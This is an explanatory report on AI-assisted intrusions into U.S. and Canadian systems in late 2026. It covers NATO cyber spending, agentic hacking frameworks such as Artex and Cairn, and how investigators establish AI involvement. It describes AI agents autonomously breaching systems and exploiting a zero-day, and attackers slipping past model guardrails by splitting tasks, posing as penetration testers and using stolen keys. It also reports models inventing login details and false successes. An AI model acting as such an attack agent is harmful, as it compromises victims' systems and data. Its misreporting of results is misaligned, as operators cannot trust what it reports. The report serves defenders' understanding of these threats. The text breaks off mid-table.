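# AI-assisted intrusions into U.S. and Canadian systems in late 2026

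## What the NATO official said, and the terms needed to follow it

An AI-assisted intrusion is an unauthorised entry into a computer system, carried out partly by an AI model. In November and early December 2026, U.S. and Canadian authorities disclosed intrusions into government and company systems, several reportedly linked to AI-driven hacking tools. The American cases include breaches at the CIA and the FBI. In Canada, intruders got into NEXCOL, the foreign ministry's online system for permits to export military and other controlled goods. The evidence that AI was involved varies a good deal from case to case.

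On 2 December, DiMolfetta and Konkel (2026) reported in Nextgov, a news site on U.S. government technology, that the NATO military alliance's spending on defending its networks had risen tenfold (*NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says*). According to their summary, NATO is also using AI to look for weaknesses in its own systems while Canadian and U.S. officials confront "intrusions involving the technology". An hour later, the story appeared in Defense One, a sister publication on military affairs, as *NATO cyberdefense spending rises 10X as AI threats grow, official says* (Konkel and DiMolfetta, 2026), with a blunter summary: "AI was used in recent penetrations of U.S., Canadian systems". Both articles are the same report by the same two reporters, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

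### Who spoke, and about what

The headline cites an unnamed "official," but the photograph that ran with both versions has "Browne" in its file name. The speaker was therefore very probably Dylan Browne, general manager of the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs the alliance's shared networks. In November, at his agency's NATO Edge conference in İzmir, Türkiye, Browne urged faster adoption of military technology so that NATO has what it needs before a conflict starts (EconoTimes, *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption*, 2026). That same week, he said that wider use of AI would teach NATO about "the underlying economics of AI models" and help it buy sensibly (Zorz, *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens*, 2026).

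It is less clear where he gave the tenfold figure. Nextgov's keywords for the story include "aws", short for Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Amazon held its annual re:Invent conference that week, which Faye's *AWS re:Invent takeaways* (2026) covers, and a NATO official could well have spoken there. But the keyword could also refer to AWS's announcement in September that NATO had approved its services for information marked NATO Restricted, the alliance's lowest classification level. *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that announcement.

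A second NATO official gave a matching account within days. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, the alliance's assistant secretary general for cyber and digital transformation, named Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as the main sources of cyber threats. InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026) gives this as one reason the alliance's annual spending on cyber defence had grown from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. InternetUA, a Ukrainian technology site, took the item from the Ukrainian agency UNN, which took it from the Turkish outlet Harici. The Russian state outlet RT carried overlapping remarks on 4 December, and its *В НАТО оценили рост уязвимости альянса перед кибератаками* (2026) credits them to a publication called Rapporteur. So these reports from several countries may well all come from a single article.

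Details can change when one outlet relays another's report. On 5 December, InternetUA put attendance at NATO's Cyber Coalition exercise at about 1,300 people. Two days later, its *НАТО провело в Естонії найбільші кібернавчання в історії Альянсу* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, put it at more than 1,800. The general direction of Ellermann-Kingombe's remarks is probably reliable, but exact figures deserve more caution.

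The official, Ellermann-Kingombe, probably did not bring up the American and Canadian breaches himself. Both summaries mention them in the outlets' own voice, without quotation marks, and the headlines credit him only with the spending and the growing threat from AI. The example he gave was the December 2025 attack on Polish power and heating sites, for which he said preparations had begun some nine months earlier. The reporters therefore appear to have added the North American breaches as context for NATO's budget. This is an inference from the wording, and a direct quotation from him could overturn it.

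### What the tenfold figure covers

"Tenfold" means little without a starting amount, a scope and the two years being compared. InternetUA reported only a loose range, "tens to hundreds of millions". That range is consistent with a tenfold rise, such as from $30 million to $300 million, but does not confirm one, because it would also fit a rise from $90 million to $200 million or from $20 million to $900 million.

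The amounts are more useful for scope, and they suggest that the figure almost certainly describes what NATO itself spends. NATO has common budgets that all the allies pay into, and each ally also has its own defence budget. A few hundred million dollars a year is a believable sum for the common budgets. Browne's agency alone is aiming for €2.7 billion in business opportunities over two years, according to EconoTimes, though that covers far more than cyber defence. The same sum would be far too small for the allies' combined national cyber budgets, since the Pentagon's alone runs to billions. Growth rates also suggest that the figure describes NATO's own spending. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) put the rise in core defence spending by European allies and Canada at nearly 20% in 2025, which the alliance presented as a record. Cyber defence could have grown faster than the rest of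 those budgets, but a tenfold jump across all of them would be extraordinary, and nobody at NATO has been reported as announcing one.

The time span is the weakest part of the claim. The two headlines and summaries include no start date, and neither does InternetUA's account of Ellermann-Kingombe's remarks, so the rise could have taken two years or ten. It did not happen within November 2026, because the figure is for annual spending, which does not climb from tens to hundreds of millions in four weeks.

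In November 2025 Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said the allies' pledge to spend 5% of GDP on defence by 2035 was an opportunity to fund cyber defence, AI and cloud computing (NATO, 2025). In May 2026 Ellermann-Kingombe warned an audience in Warsaw that AI was cutting the time defenders have to find and repair flaws, according to TVP World's *Cyber is at the center of modern war, NATO chief warns*. According to RT, NATO has spent the past year testing its own systems with advanced AI models and training staff to use them. The breaches that came to light in November 2026 can illustrate why NATO is spending more, but they cannot have caused the rise because the pledge came first.

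Some of the money is spent on AI itself. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, published on 17 November, describes how NATO's core institutions get access to the company's cybersecurity models through Daybreak, a programme for vetted defenders. At its peak, NATO's use reached 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI, which sells the service. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and the total counts both what goes into the models and what comes out. The figure measures how much text the models processed and doesn't show how many flaws they found or how many intruders they kept out.

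### The basic terms

News reports on these events use several words loosely, and some of the confusion is easy to avoid.

An *intrusion*, or breach, is unauthorised entry into a computer system, whether or not the intruder took any data. Defense One uses "penetrations" to mean intrusions in this sense. But in *penetration testing*, specialists attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Intruders and testers can use identical techniques, so a tool built for testing can work just as well for an intruder.

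An *outage* is a loss of service from any cause, such as a faulty update, a cut cable or an attack. Many intrusions cause no outage, because an intruder who wants to read files unnoticed has good reason to keep the system running. RT ended its item on NATO's cyber warnings by recalling a Microsoft failure that it said had lasted more than a day and affected 74 countries. Mentioning the failure there suggests an attack, but an outage alone shows only that a service stopped working.

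A *zero-day* is a software flaw that attackers can use to break in before the software's maker knows of it or has a fix. Once the maker publishes a fix, anyone who has not installed it remains exposed. Ellermann-Kingombe warned that AI could shrink the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use by attackers to hours, perhaps minutes. In the past, he said, the gap could last years, and defenders had weeks or months to close the flaw. He was describing a possibility, and the reports of his remarks give no measurements to support it.

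Defenders have provided better evidence that AI models can find real flaws. The EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and CERT-EU, the response team for EU institutions, used several advanced models and other tools to review 27 software projects. Zorz reports that the projects' maintainers assessed 88 of the suspected flaws and confirmed 95% of them. Poland's national response team used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in the operating system of MikroTik, a maker of network equipment. The team's researchers directed the search and checked each finding on real systems. An attacker with similar models and patience could presumably find such flaws too, and would not report them.

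*Privileged access* means control of an account with administrator powers. A government that admits an intruder had it is admitting to a considerably worse breach than the theft of an ordinary user's password, which usually gives access to one person's mail and files. With an administrator's account, an intruder can open other people's mail and files, create new accounts and change the records that investigators later rely on.

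*Attribution* is the judgement of who carried out an intrusion. It can be formal and public, as in July 2026, when the *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2026), issued by NATO's main decision-making body, condemned Russia by name for malicious cyber activities against allies and partners. It can also reach the public second-hand. The Financial Times reported, in an account relayed by InternetUA, that Western intelligence services had linked the Polish energy attack to Turla, a hacking group under Russia's security service, the FSB. Attribution is separate from the question of whether AI was used. Investigators may recognise an AI tool without knowing who ran it, or know the group well but find no trace of AI.

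An *AI agent* is an AI model that plans, uses software tools and acts on the results with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new question after each answer, an agent keeps working toward a goal, using the result of each step to choose the next. Defenders use agents as well. At NATO's 2026 Crossed Swords exercise, participants built and tested agents for cyber operations, with an emphasis on keeping humans in charge.

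### Three things that "AI-assisted" can mean

Nextgov's phrase "intrusions involving the technology" could be accurate about very different events.

In the mildest case, a chatbot drafts a deceptive email meant to persuade an employee to give up a password or open a harmful file. A person chooses the target, sends the message and does everything that follows. AI saves some time and removes the clumsy grammar that used to give such messages away, but the intrusion is otherwise conventional. It is still not trivial. The security company Palo Alto Networks (2025) told a U.S. House committee that deceptive emails had again become the most common way for attackers to get into systems.

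A model can also write attack code. The person in charge still decides where to use it and what to do once inside, but no longer needs the skill to write it or the money to hire someone who can. Palo Alto Networks expected AI to make custom malicious software much cheaper, leading to many more variants, so that defensive products that recognise known samples would miss more of them. The company sells products that compete with those, which is a reason to read its forecast with some care, though its reasoning is sound enough.

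At the most automated end of the range, AI agents run the operation. A person picks the target and perhaps approves certain steps, while the agents look for weaknesses, try to exploit them, and decide how to use any access they gain. One operator can then pursue many targets at once, and the work continues while the operator sleeps. Officials worry most about this case, and headlines about AI hacking tend to suggest it even when the known facts would also fit a person using a chatbot to write a phishing email.

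Speed is a poor way to tell whether AI agents carried out a theft, because some attackers were already fast before agents became as capable as they are now. In a controlled experiment, Palo Alto Networks' researchers found that AI assistance could cut the time to steal data to 25 minutes, which the company called a hundredfold increase in speed. That implies a starting point of nearly 42 hours. But in the real incidents the company recorded in 2024, attackers removed data in under five hours in a quarter of cases, and in under an hour in one case in five.

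Stronger evidence comes from traces of the software that directs the agents. The U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal civilian networks, calls such software an agentic offensive framework. Two of these frameworks, Artex and Cairn, appear in the reports of late 2026.

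## How the AI hacking tools work

An agentic offensive framework is a program that connects an AI model to hacking tools and keeps the model working toward a goal. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert issued on 1 December, listed five: Artex, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. Google had already used the term on 30 October in *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), a guide for organisations dealing with such attacks.

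CISA's alert and the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a warning of 13 November, use the term "super intelligence (SI) agents" for what nearly everyone else calls "AI agents". The term does not mean a more powerful kind of machine. Nextgov reported in October that the State Department had ordered "super intelligence" wording in all its official communications, and the two agencies are probably following the same policy.

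In ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike compared the model to a car's engine and the framework, which programmers also call a harness, to the body, chassis and wheels. A language model on its own only produces text. It can explain how to check a server for outdated software, but it needs the framework to connect to the server.

### From a goal to an intrusion

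An operator starts by typing a goal in ordinary words, such as obtaining the customer records of a particular company. The framework sends this to the model with a description of the available tools, and the model returns a list of tasks: find out which of the company's systems face the internet, see what software they run, and look for known weaknesses. An agent carries out each task by running an existing security tool, usually of a kind that penetration testers have used for years. The tool's output goes back to the model as text, and the model uses it to choose the next task.

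Suppose the first scan shows that the company maintains its main website well but runs old software on a neglected supplier portal. The next task will probably target the portal. If the first attempt fails, the error message also goes back to the model, which proposes another approach. This continues until the agents reach the goal, the money for the model runs out or somebody stops the program.

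Scanners that run a fixed list of checks have existed for decades, but a person with some experience had to read the results and decide what to try. In an agentic offensive framework, the model does much of that reading and deciding. According to the FBI, attackers have used Artex to automate several phases of an intrusion, from initially surveying a target to copying out data, with little human involvement after someone sets the objective.

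The tools still need a little human involvement. A person picks the target and the goal, finds computers to run the framework on, and arranges access to a model. Someone also has to decide what to do with the results, such as whether to sell stolen records, extort their owner, or search the records for intelligence.

People also need to check the work. According to a summary by the security vendor Bricklayer, the AI company Anthropic found that the model used in an AI-run campaign in 2025 sometimes made up login details and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Early mistakes could also cause later ones. The loop catches some of these errors, because an invented password fails as soon as an agent tries it. A false report of success is harder to catch. If the model reports that it has found secret files, an operator has to open them to check.

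On 16 November, Otto (2026) reported in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers had used a system Google's researchers call exploit_agent. Security companies had already described several earlier cases as "autonomous" or "near-autonomous", and there is no agreed line between these labels and "fully automated". It is more useful to know which stages ran without a person and who chose the target, details that headlines about "autonomous" attacks tend to omit.

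### Where Artex and Cairn came from

A developer using the name "Autumn-27" published the Artex tool in July 2026 as open-source software, which anyone could read, copy and change. The developer said it was for authorised security testing of a defined list of systems that the owner had agreed to have attacked. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, named the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer.

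Greig dates Artex's release to August. The FBI dates it to July, as does a New York Times article that Singapore's The Straits Times ran as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). The two dates may be a few days apart. The FBI says Artex collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 "stars", a kind of public bookmark, within ten weeks. If those ten weeks ended when the developer withdrew the software on 8 October, it came out around 30 July.

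Attackers were using Artex, a penetration-testing tool, by August at the latest. The New York Times wrote that they had "adapted" it, and some attackers have certainly altered it, but such a tool needs very little adapting because a program cannot reliably check whether its user has permission to test a system.

After reports of abuse, the developer denied responsibility for crimes committed with the tool and took the code down, but the takedown had limited effect. Cox (2026), in *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, found several people still distributing the code in late November, and the FBI mentions modified versions, translations and a paid edition.

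Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices, found 1,465 publicly reachable machines running Artex (Lake, 2026, *ARTEX*). The FBI's figure of more than 1,600 also comes from Censys research, and the number may have risen between the two counts. Both figures leave out copies behind firewalls and may include copies installed by legitimate testers or curious students, so they are a rough measure of Artex's spread, not a count of attackers.

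Cairn is also an open-source penetration-testing framework. It became widely known on 12 November through *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks. Mirko Zorz reported in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) that Chinese-speaking attackers had targeted at least 19 organisations and got access or data at 10 of them. Google has since reported Cairn in the U.S. aerospace sector. Its researchers said the tool was good at working from a single internet address to the attacker's objective, according to Greig (2026) in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*.

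The other three tools on CISA's list have had much less press. PentAGI is an open-source system that divides a penetration test among several specialised agents. HexStrike is a connector that lets a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT run a large collection of existing security tools. Cyber Strike AI combines a model and a similar collection of tools on one platform. CISA has not broken down its cases by tool, so readers can't tell from its alert how often attackers use each one.

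Artex is so well known that, as ABC News observed, people use its name for AI hacking tools in general. When an unnamed official tells a reporter that hackers used Artex, the official may mean that investigators found that particular program, or only that the attack looked automated.

### The models behind the tools, and whether their makers can block them

Artex uses a separate AI model that its user connects, often with a key, a code that gives a program access to a paid AI service. According to the FBI, Artex can work with Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, xAI's Grok and the Chinese models DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi.

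Attackers seem to prefer the Chinese models. DeepSeek's Flash models were by far the most common on the attacker-controlled copies of Artex that investigators analysed. The FBI says attackers chose them because they are capable enough, cost relatively little, and showed no observable guardrails when the user described the work as penetration testing. Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse certain requests. Less is public about the models behind Cairn, but Unit 42 filed its report under the keywords "DeepSeek" and "guardrails", which suggests a similar preference.

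A company that runs a model on its own servers can block some of this by training the model to refuse, watching for suspicious patterns and closing accounts. But a penetration tester and a criminal hacker may send identical requests. A model that refused all such requests would be useless to people defending networks, including the Polish team that found flaws in MikroTik's software with OpenAI's models. A company can get around this by checking the customer instead of the request, as OpenAI does in the programme for vetted defenders that serves NATO.

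Vetting fails if the attacker uses somebody else's account. Amazon's investigators found groups running Artex to steal keys for AI services on a large scale. The groups then used the stolen keys to pay for the model that searched for more keys, Greig reported from Amazon's study. The model's provider sees that traffic under the name of a paying customer. It can cancel the key once it notices, but by then the attacker may have others.

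DeepSeek and several other developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with suitable computers can download and run these models, and no company can then see the requests or cut off access. Because a framework like Artex accepts many models, an attacker banned by one provider can also switch to another by changing a setting.

Cyderes, which sells security monitoring, argued after the 2025 campaign that defenders cannot rely on AI companies' safeguards alone. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the record of Artex supports it. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes ways to make the safeguards harder to dodge. AI companies would report agent attacks in a standard format, and they and cloud companies would use a new exchange to find and disrupt the attacks where they originate. Cloud companies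 matter because many people who run a downloaded model do so on rented machines. The exchange would do little against someone with their own hardware.

So a model's maker can make such attacks more expensive and less convenient on its own service. It cannot disable Artex.

### How much skill an attacker needs

The FBI describes Artex as a tool that lets people with minimal technical expertise carry out complex operations against many targets at once. "Even my grandmother can use it," Guillaume Valadon of the security company GitGuardian told ABC News. The original interface is in Chinese, but Microsoft says other developers have published versions in other languages. Meyers said that a few years ago many people wanted to break into systems but lacked the ability, and that now the intention is enough.

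How often beginners succeed is less clear. The FBI singles out two campaigns. In one, hackers compromised the backup service of ConnectWise, whose software other companies use to manage their computers. Microsoft linked that attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state, who are not beginners. The other campaign hit South Korean financial institutions and exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. Those attackers wanted money, but the FBI gives no indication of how skilled they were.

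Censys found well over a thousand machines where a hacking tool's control panel was visible to the whole internet, which is a careless way to run such a tool. One operator may run several of these machines, and some presumably belonged to testers. Still, the count is consistent with the FBI's picture of a tool that has reached people who do not fully understand it.

With these tools, starting an attack is easier than profiting from one. Someone with no training can type a goal and may get into a poorly defended system. But they still need some judgement to tell whether the result is genuine, keep their access and turn it into money, and they probably need more help than the tool gives.

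### The same methods, many more attempts

CISA's main claim is that these frameworks let attackers work faster, attack more organisations and use a greater variety of routes into each, without changing the tactics and techniques they use or the vulnerabilities they target. Meyers similarly told ABC News that the tools do what humans would do, only faster and across more targets.

CISA's claim has at least one possible exception. Amazon says attackers using Cairn may have discovered a zero-day. That zero-day could still be a new example of a familiar kind of weakness, and CISA's claim holds for most cases.

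A simple calculation shows what "speed and scale" can mean. **The figures below are illustrative, not measurements.** Say that a skilled person needs four hours to survey a target and try the likeliest ways in, and works an eight-hour day. Say that agents need three hours, run around the clock, and can work on 20 targets at once. The number of attempts in a day is then:

attempts at once × hours worked ÷ hours per attempt

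| Way of working | Attempts at once | Hours worked | Hours per attempt | Targets attempted per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person, by hand | 1 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Agents, one target at a time | 1 | 24 | 3 | 8 |
| Agents, 20 targets at a time | 20 | 24 | 3 | 160 |

The last row is 80 times the first. Working on 20 targets at once accounts for a factor of 20, working through the night for a factor of 3, and working faster on each target for a factor of only about 1.3. The gain in this example comes mostly from doing many things at the same time, although the FBI wrote of intrusions at "machine speed".

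The three-hour figure comes from real cases. The FBI reported that some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours, and Canada's Cyber Centre has given a similar figure. Because these intrusions were fast and successful, the figure overstates how well the agents typically perform. Other attempts may take much longer or fail.

Human checking can also cancel much of the advantage of running many agents. If the operator spends 15 minutes checking the result of each attempt, they can check only 32 in an eight-hour day. To keep up with 160 attempts, the operator would have to check only one result in five and trust the model to pick the right ones. The errors that Anthropic described are therefore a major limit on scale, because a model that often reports false successes uses up the operator's time, and running more agents does not add to that time.

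The scale of real campaigns is at least compatible with these numbers. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers behind the ConnectWise campaign targeted hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to some of them. One person making two attempts a day would need 150 working days, about seven months, to get through 300 organisations, while at 160 attempts a day it would take less than two days. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because the attackers gained a route to more than 2,250 of a supplier's customers' systems by breaking into the supplier, a method hackers used long before they had AI agents.

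Not every attempted intrusion succeeds. The Cairn campaign succeeded in 10 of at least 19 attempts, but that rate can't be reliably applied to a list of 160 random companies. Firms that help victims after a breach told Reuters that they had seen between 30% and 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier, according to Greig. That steep rise may be an underestimate, because some of the firms were so busy that they were turning victims away, but it is still far below a factor of 80. Many attempts must fail, and the attackers who have these tools may not be using them at full capacity.

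Scale also puts small or obscure systems at greater risk. An attacker working by hand has limited time and will tend to pass over them, but there is less reason to skip them when another attempt takes almost no effort. The FBI found Artex especially good at exploiting systems that get less attention than an organisation's main applications, such as supplier portals, employee apps and old services that nobody has switched off. Organisations that were safe mainly because they were not worth an attacker's time have lost some of that protection.

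Agents that try many things quickly generate a lot of unusual traffic, which may well set off alarms. Zeljka Zorz (2026), in *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*, describes this as trading stealth for speed, and Google's researchers came to the same view of the tools they studied. The FBI worries that the agents will finish before defenders have time to act on the alarms, which is a particular problem for an organisation where nobody watches them at night.

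### The 2025 espionage campaign and what has changed since

In November 2025 Anthropic published the first detailed account of a spying campaign run largely by AI. The company said a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and used it to target roughly 30 organisations, breaking into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a handful of decision points in each operation. The attackers got round Claude's guardrails by splitting the job into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be a security firm doing defensive tests. Anthropic detected the activity, closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

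This was an exception at the time. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual report by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, concluded that most successful intrusions in 2025 still came from human mistakes and badly run systems, not directly from AI.

In July 2026, Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an attack in which AI agents, working with little human help, mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and removed more than 2,564 personnel records in about four days. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, published by Tenable, a company that sells tools for finding security weaknesses, treats the attack as one of seven related incidents. In September, Google still described the more advanced attackers as beginning to move from simple prompting to agents. Two months later, its researchers reported a fully automated attack.

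The models have improved over that year, but the spread of ready-made frameworks may matter more. The group in Anthropic's report built its own framework. Free ones such as PentAGI and HexStrike were already available in 2025, and by November 2026 CISA had responded to numerous incidents in which attackers used such tools. The 2025 group also depended on a single company's model, so that company could see what the group was doing and cut it off. No AI company can do that when an attacker runs Artex on a downloaded model.

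## How investigators establish that AI was used

Investigators almost always reconstruct an intrusion afterwards, using records on the victim's machines, the servers the attack came from and, occasionally, the files of the company that supplied the AI model. Some of this evidence identifies a particular tool, but some shows only that something worked quickly, which does not establish that AI was used because ordinary software has worked quickly for decades.

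### Remains of a known tool

The most useful evidence a victim can find is a mark that only one tool is known to leave. Huntress, which monitors its customers' networks for intruders, describes several in *ARTEX Intrusions*. It saw odd strings containing "zz" and leaked "intent IDs", which are apparently labels that Artex gives to its own tasks. A person has no reason to type these labels, so they are good evidence that Artex ran.

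These marks do not show who ran Artex or whether that person had permission. An authorised penetration test that nobody mentioned to the security team would leave the same marks. Since the code is public, an intruder could also plant them, though most would have little apparent reason to. Intruders have more reason to remove them, and modified versions of Artex are already in circulation, so a log without these marks does not rule the tool out.

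Cairn may be harder to recognise. Eyal Sela of the security company Gambit said that it is a general-purpose problem solver with no built-in structure for cyberattacks, which makes its behaviour less predictable (Greig, 2026, *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day*).

Even a clear sign of AI use is evidence only about the stage of the intrusion where investigators find it. Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had DeepSeek's model look for targets and start attacks without human intervention, but the hacker carried out the confirmed break-ins manually. Anyone who saw only the automated scanning could easily have attributed the whole campaign to the AI.

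Usually only the victim, and any specialists it hires, can read these logs. Outsiders can sometimes see where an attack comes from. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a federal agency, reported in its advisory *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (21 November 2026) that servers running Artex had been targeting Canadian organisations for several months. Of the AI hacking infrastructure the agency had identified worldwide, about 46% was associated with Artex, 28% with Cyber Strike AI and 14% with PentAGI. But it also warned that such targeting "is not an indication of compromise". A targeted organisation has reason to check its systems, but they may still be secure.

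### Speed and parallel work

Huntress also counted more than 270 commands in an hour, or about one every 13 seconds. Few people could read each result and choose a sensible next step at that pace for long. A script, which is a prepared list of commands, could run far faster.

Quick changes of approach are stronger evidence of AI, because a simple script stops or repeats itself when it hits an unexpected error. If an intruder switches methods within seconds on many systems at once, an AI agent is the most likely explanation, though a large team with good scripts could produce a similar pattern. Each victim sees only the activity on its own systems, so a cloud company with many affected customers can more easily notice the parallel work.

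The best-known claim about speed is that Storm-0940 in some cases took under three hours to pick a target and obtain privileged access to the target's cloud systems. It comes from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat bulletin*, published on 25 October 2026. Storm-0940 is Microsoft's name for the group it linked to the ConnectWise attack.

The Cyber Centre took the figure from another source, very probably Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026), published four days earlier. The FBI's matching figure may well have the same origin, so the two should not count as independent measurements. Greig later wrote that Canadian officials had "dealt with" such incidents, but the bulletin passage describes a campaign against hundreds of organisations and does not place any of the fast cases in Canada.

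It is hard to tell whether three hours is quick, because published measurements of other intruders cover a different part of the attack. They usually give "breakout time", which Global News describes as the time from the initial attack to reaching a target's high-value assets.

| Measurement | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940 using Artex, some cases | Attacker selects a target | Privileged access to cloud systems | Under 3 hours |
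| Breakout time, 2021 average | Initial attack | Access to high-value assets | 98 minutes |
| Breakout time, 2025 average | Initial attack | Access to high-value assets | 29 minutes |
| Breakout time, 2025 fastest | Initial attack | Access to high-value assets | 27 seconds |

The 2021 average is the better guide to what people can do without AI agents, because some of the intruders of 2025 probably had help from AI. If an intruder took 98 minutes of the three hours to break out, 82 minutes would remain to choose a target, study it and get in. That is little time, but believable against an organisation with weak passwords. The subtraction is rough, since reaching a valuable system is not the same as gaining administrator powers. The comparison also sets the quick cases of one campaign against an average for many intruders, which makes Artex look faster than it should.

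Speed alone does not prove that attackers used AI. A skilled person could have managed any one of the three-hour intrusions. Repeating them across many organisations almost certainly takes automation, but attackers automated password testing and scanning long before they had language models. The Cyber Centre noted that none of the group's techniques were new. The case for AI use in the Storm-0940 campaign depends on Microsoft's identification of Artex.

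A slow pace doesn't rule out AI. In one operation that Amazon studied, AI agents took 148 actions in 16 hours, about one every six and a half minutes. A person could easily keep up that pace until they needed sleep.

### Code that a model wrote

Investigators who recover a malicious program can look for signs that a model wrote it. Models tend to explain every step in neat comments and sometimes call functions that do not exist. Occasionally a programmer mistakenly pastes in part of the model's reply, including a remark addressed to the user, which is strong evidence. Tidy comments are weak evidence because careful people also write them and an attacker can delete them in seconds.

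The larger difficulty is that programmers of all kinds now use AI to write code. A model may have written the program months before the intrusion, for somebody who then sold it to the intruder. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (March 2026) distinguishes AI used as an accelerator from AI used as a weapon, and model-written code alone supports only the first description. However, anyone with a copy of the program can examine it, so other specialists can check the claim that a model wrote it.

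### Account records at AI companies

A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what a user asked and what the model answered, which gives it a more direct view of the AI's part in an attack than any victim has. This access let Anthropic describe the 2025 spying campaign in detail, including, as ChannelLife reported, that a person selected and prioritised the targets before handing over to the AI.

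The AI company first has to find the attackers' account, and outsiders can help. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) describes how Microsoft gave OpenAI details of known attackers' infrastructure, which OpenAI could then use to look for misuse of its platform.

An AI company's account records have gaps. A stolen key leads investigators to the wrong customer, and a downloaded model leaves no account records. Investigators also need the victim's logs to confirm any success claimed in the model's output. If the attacker used a Chinese company's own service, that company may hold records, but American and Canadian investigators probably have little chance of getting them. In every case, the public depends on what the AI company decides to publish.

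### An attacker's exposed server: Amazon's report on Cairn

Attackers sometimes leave their own records exposed. On 10 September 2026, Amazon's analysts found a server running Cairn that anyone on the internet could access without a password. The server held the operator's prompts and the agents' output. CJ Moses, a security chief at Amazon, published the findings on 20 November.

Greig reports that the operator wrote in Simplified Chinese, gave Cairn a set of internet addresses and told it to "obtain shell access", meaning enough control of a machine to run commands on it. The addresses belonged to universities in East Asia outside mainland China. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026), an account on a small AI news site, the campaign began on 8 September and lasted roughly 48 hours. Amazon must therefore have found the server at about the time the campaign ended.

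Most of what the agents tried failed, including the 16-hour operation. In another failed operation, the agents spent more than six hours testing over 30,000 combinations of login details for 80 real usernames, or about 375 guesses for each. A conventional password-guessing program could have had the same result.

One attempt succeeded. The agents came across MONAI Label, an open-source program for labelling medical images, and found a flaw in how it handled uploaded files. Amazon, quoted in IANS's *AI agents linked to China exploited Medical Software Zero-Day* (2026), said they went from mapping the program's interface to writing files of their choice on the server in about 11 minutes. They gained full administrator ("root") control only later. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* (2026) combines the two steps, which makes the agents look faster than they were.

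Amazon did not observe the activity live, but it had both the operator's instructions and the agents' output. Together, these records are strong evidence that the agents chose their own steps once they had a target and a goal. Amazon also published the failures, which makes its account of the success easier to believe.

Other parts of the report are inferences. Amazon has "high confidence" that the flaw was a zero-day because it found no fix, advisory or earlier mention of it. This is a reasonable test of what was publicly known, but another hacker could have found the flaw earlier and kept quiet. In that case, the agents would still have found it without being told where to look, which matters more to defenders.

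MONAI Label's developers have since published an advisory that rates the flaw critical. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* that CISA also added the flaw to its list and told federal agencies to fix it. These steps support the claim that the flaw is real and serious, but not the claim that AI found it, because CISA would have given agencies the same instruction if a person had found it.

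The evidence is thinner for the second university. Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* reports that the operator directed the agents through a tunnel into the university's network, and that Amazon inferred the attacker had used the same flaw to take over the server there. Greig's article states as fact that the flaw was reused.

Amazon has only "moderate confidence" in the link to China, which it based partly on the language of the prompts and the time zone. Both are easy to fake, but the operator forgot to put a password on the server, so this was probably not an elaborate deception. Amazon declined to name the universities or their country, so outsiders cannot ask the victims to check its findings against their logs.

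An exposed server could also belong to a researcher or a student practising on their own machines, so investigators must match its records to real victims before calling the activity an attack. These servers probably give a skewed picture of attackers, because careful attackers do not leave their servers exposed. Decoy systems partly avoid this bias. Moses reported that from 3 October to 5 November, Amazon's network of decoys captured requests from Artex agents that included the agents' working memory of real campaigns.

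### Four levels of evidence

Readers usually see someone's claim about the traces rather than the traces themselves. Public claims that AI was used in the breaches of late 2026 rest on one or more of four things.

| Level of evidence | Who stands behind the claim | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| On-record government or victim statement | A named person or organisation | Often brief, with no technical detail |
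| Anonymous officials | People known to the reporter but not to the reader | The reader cannot judge what the speaker knows or wants |
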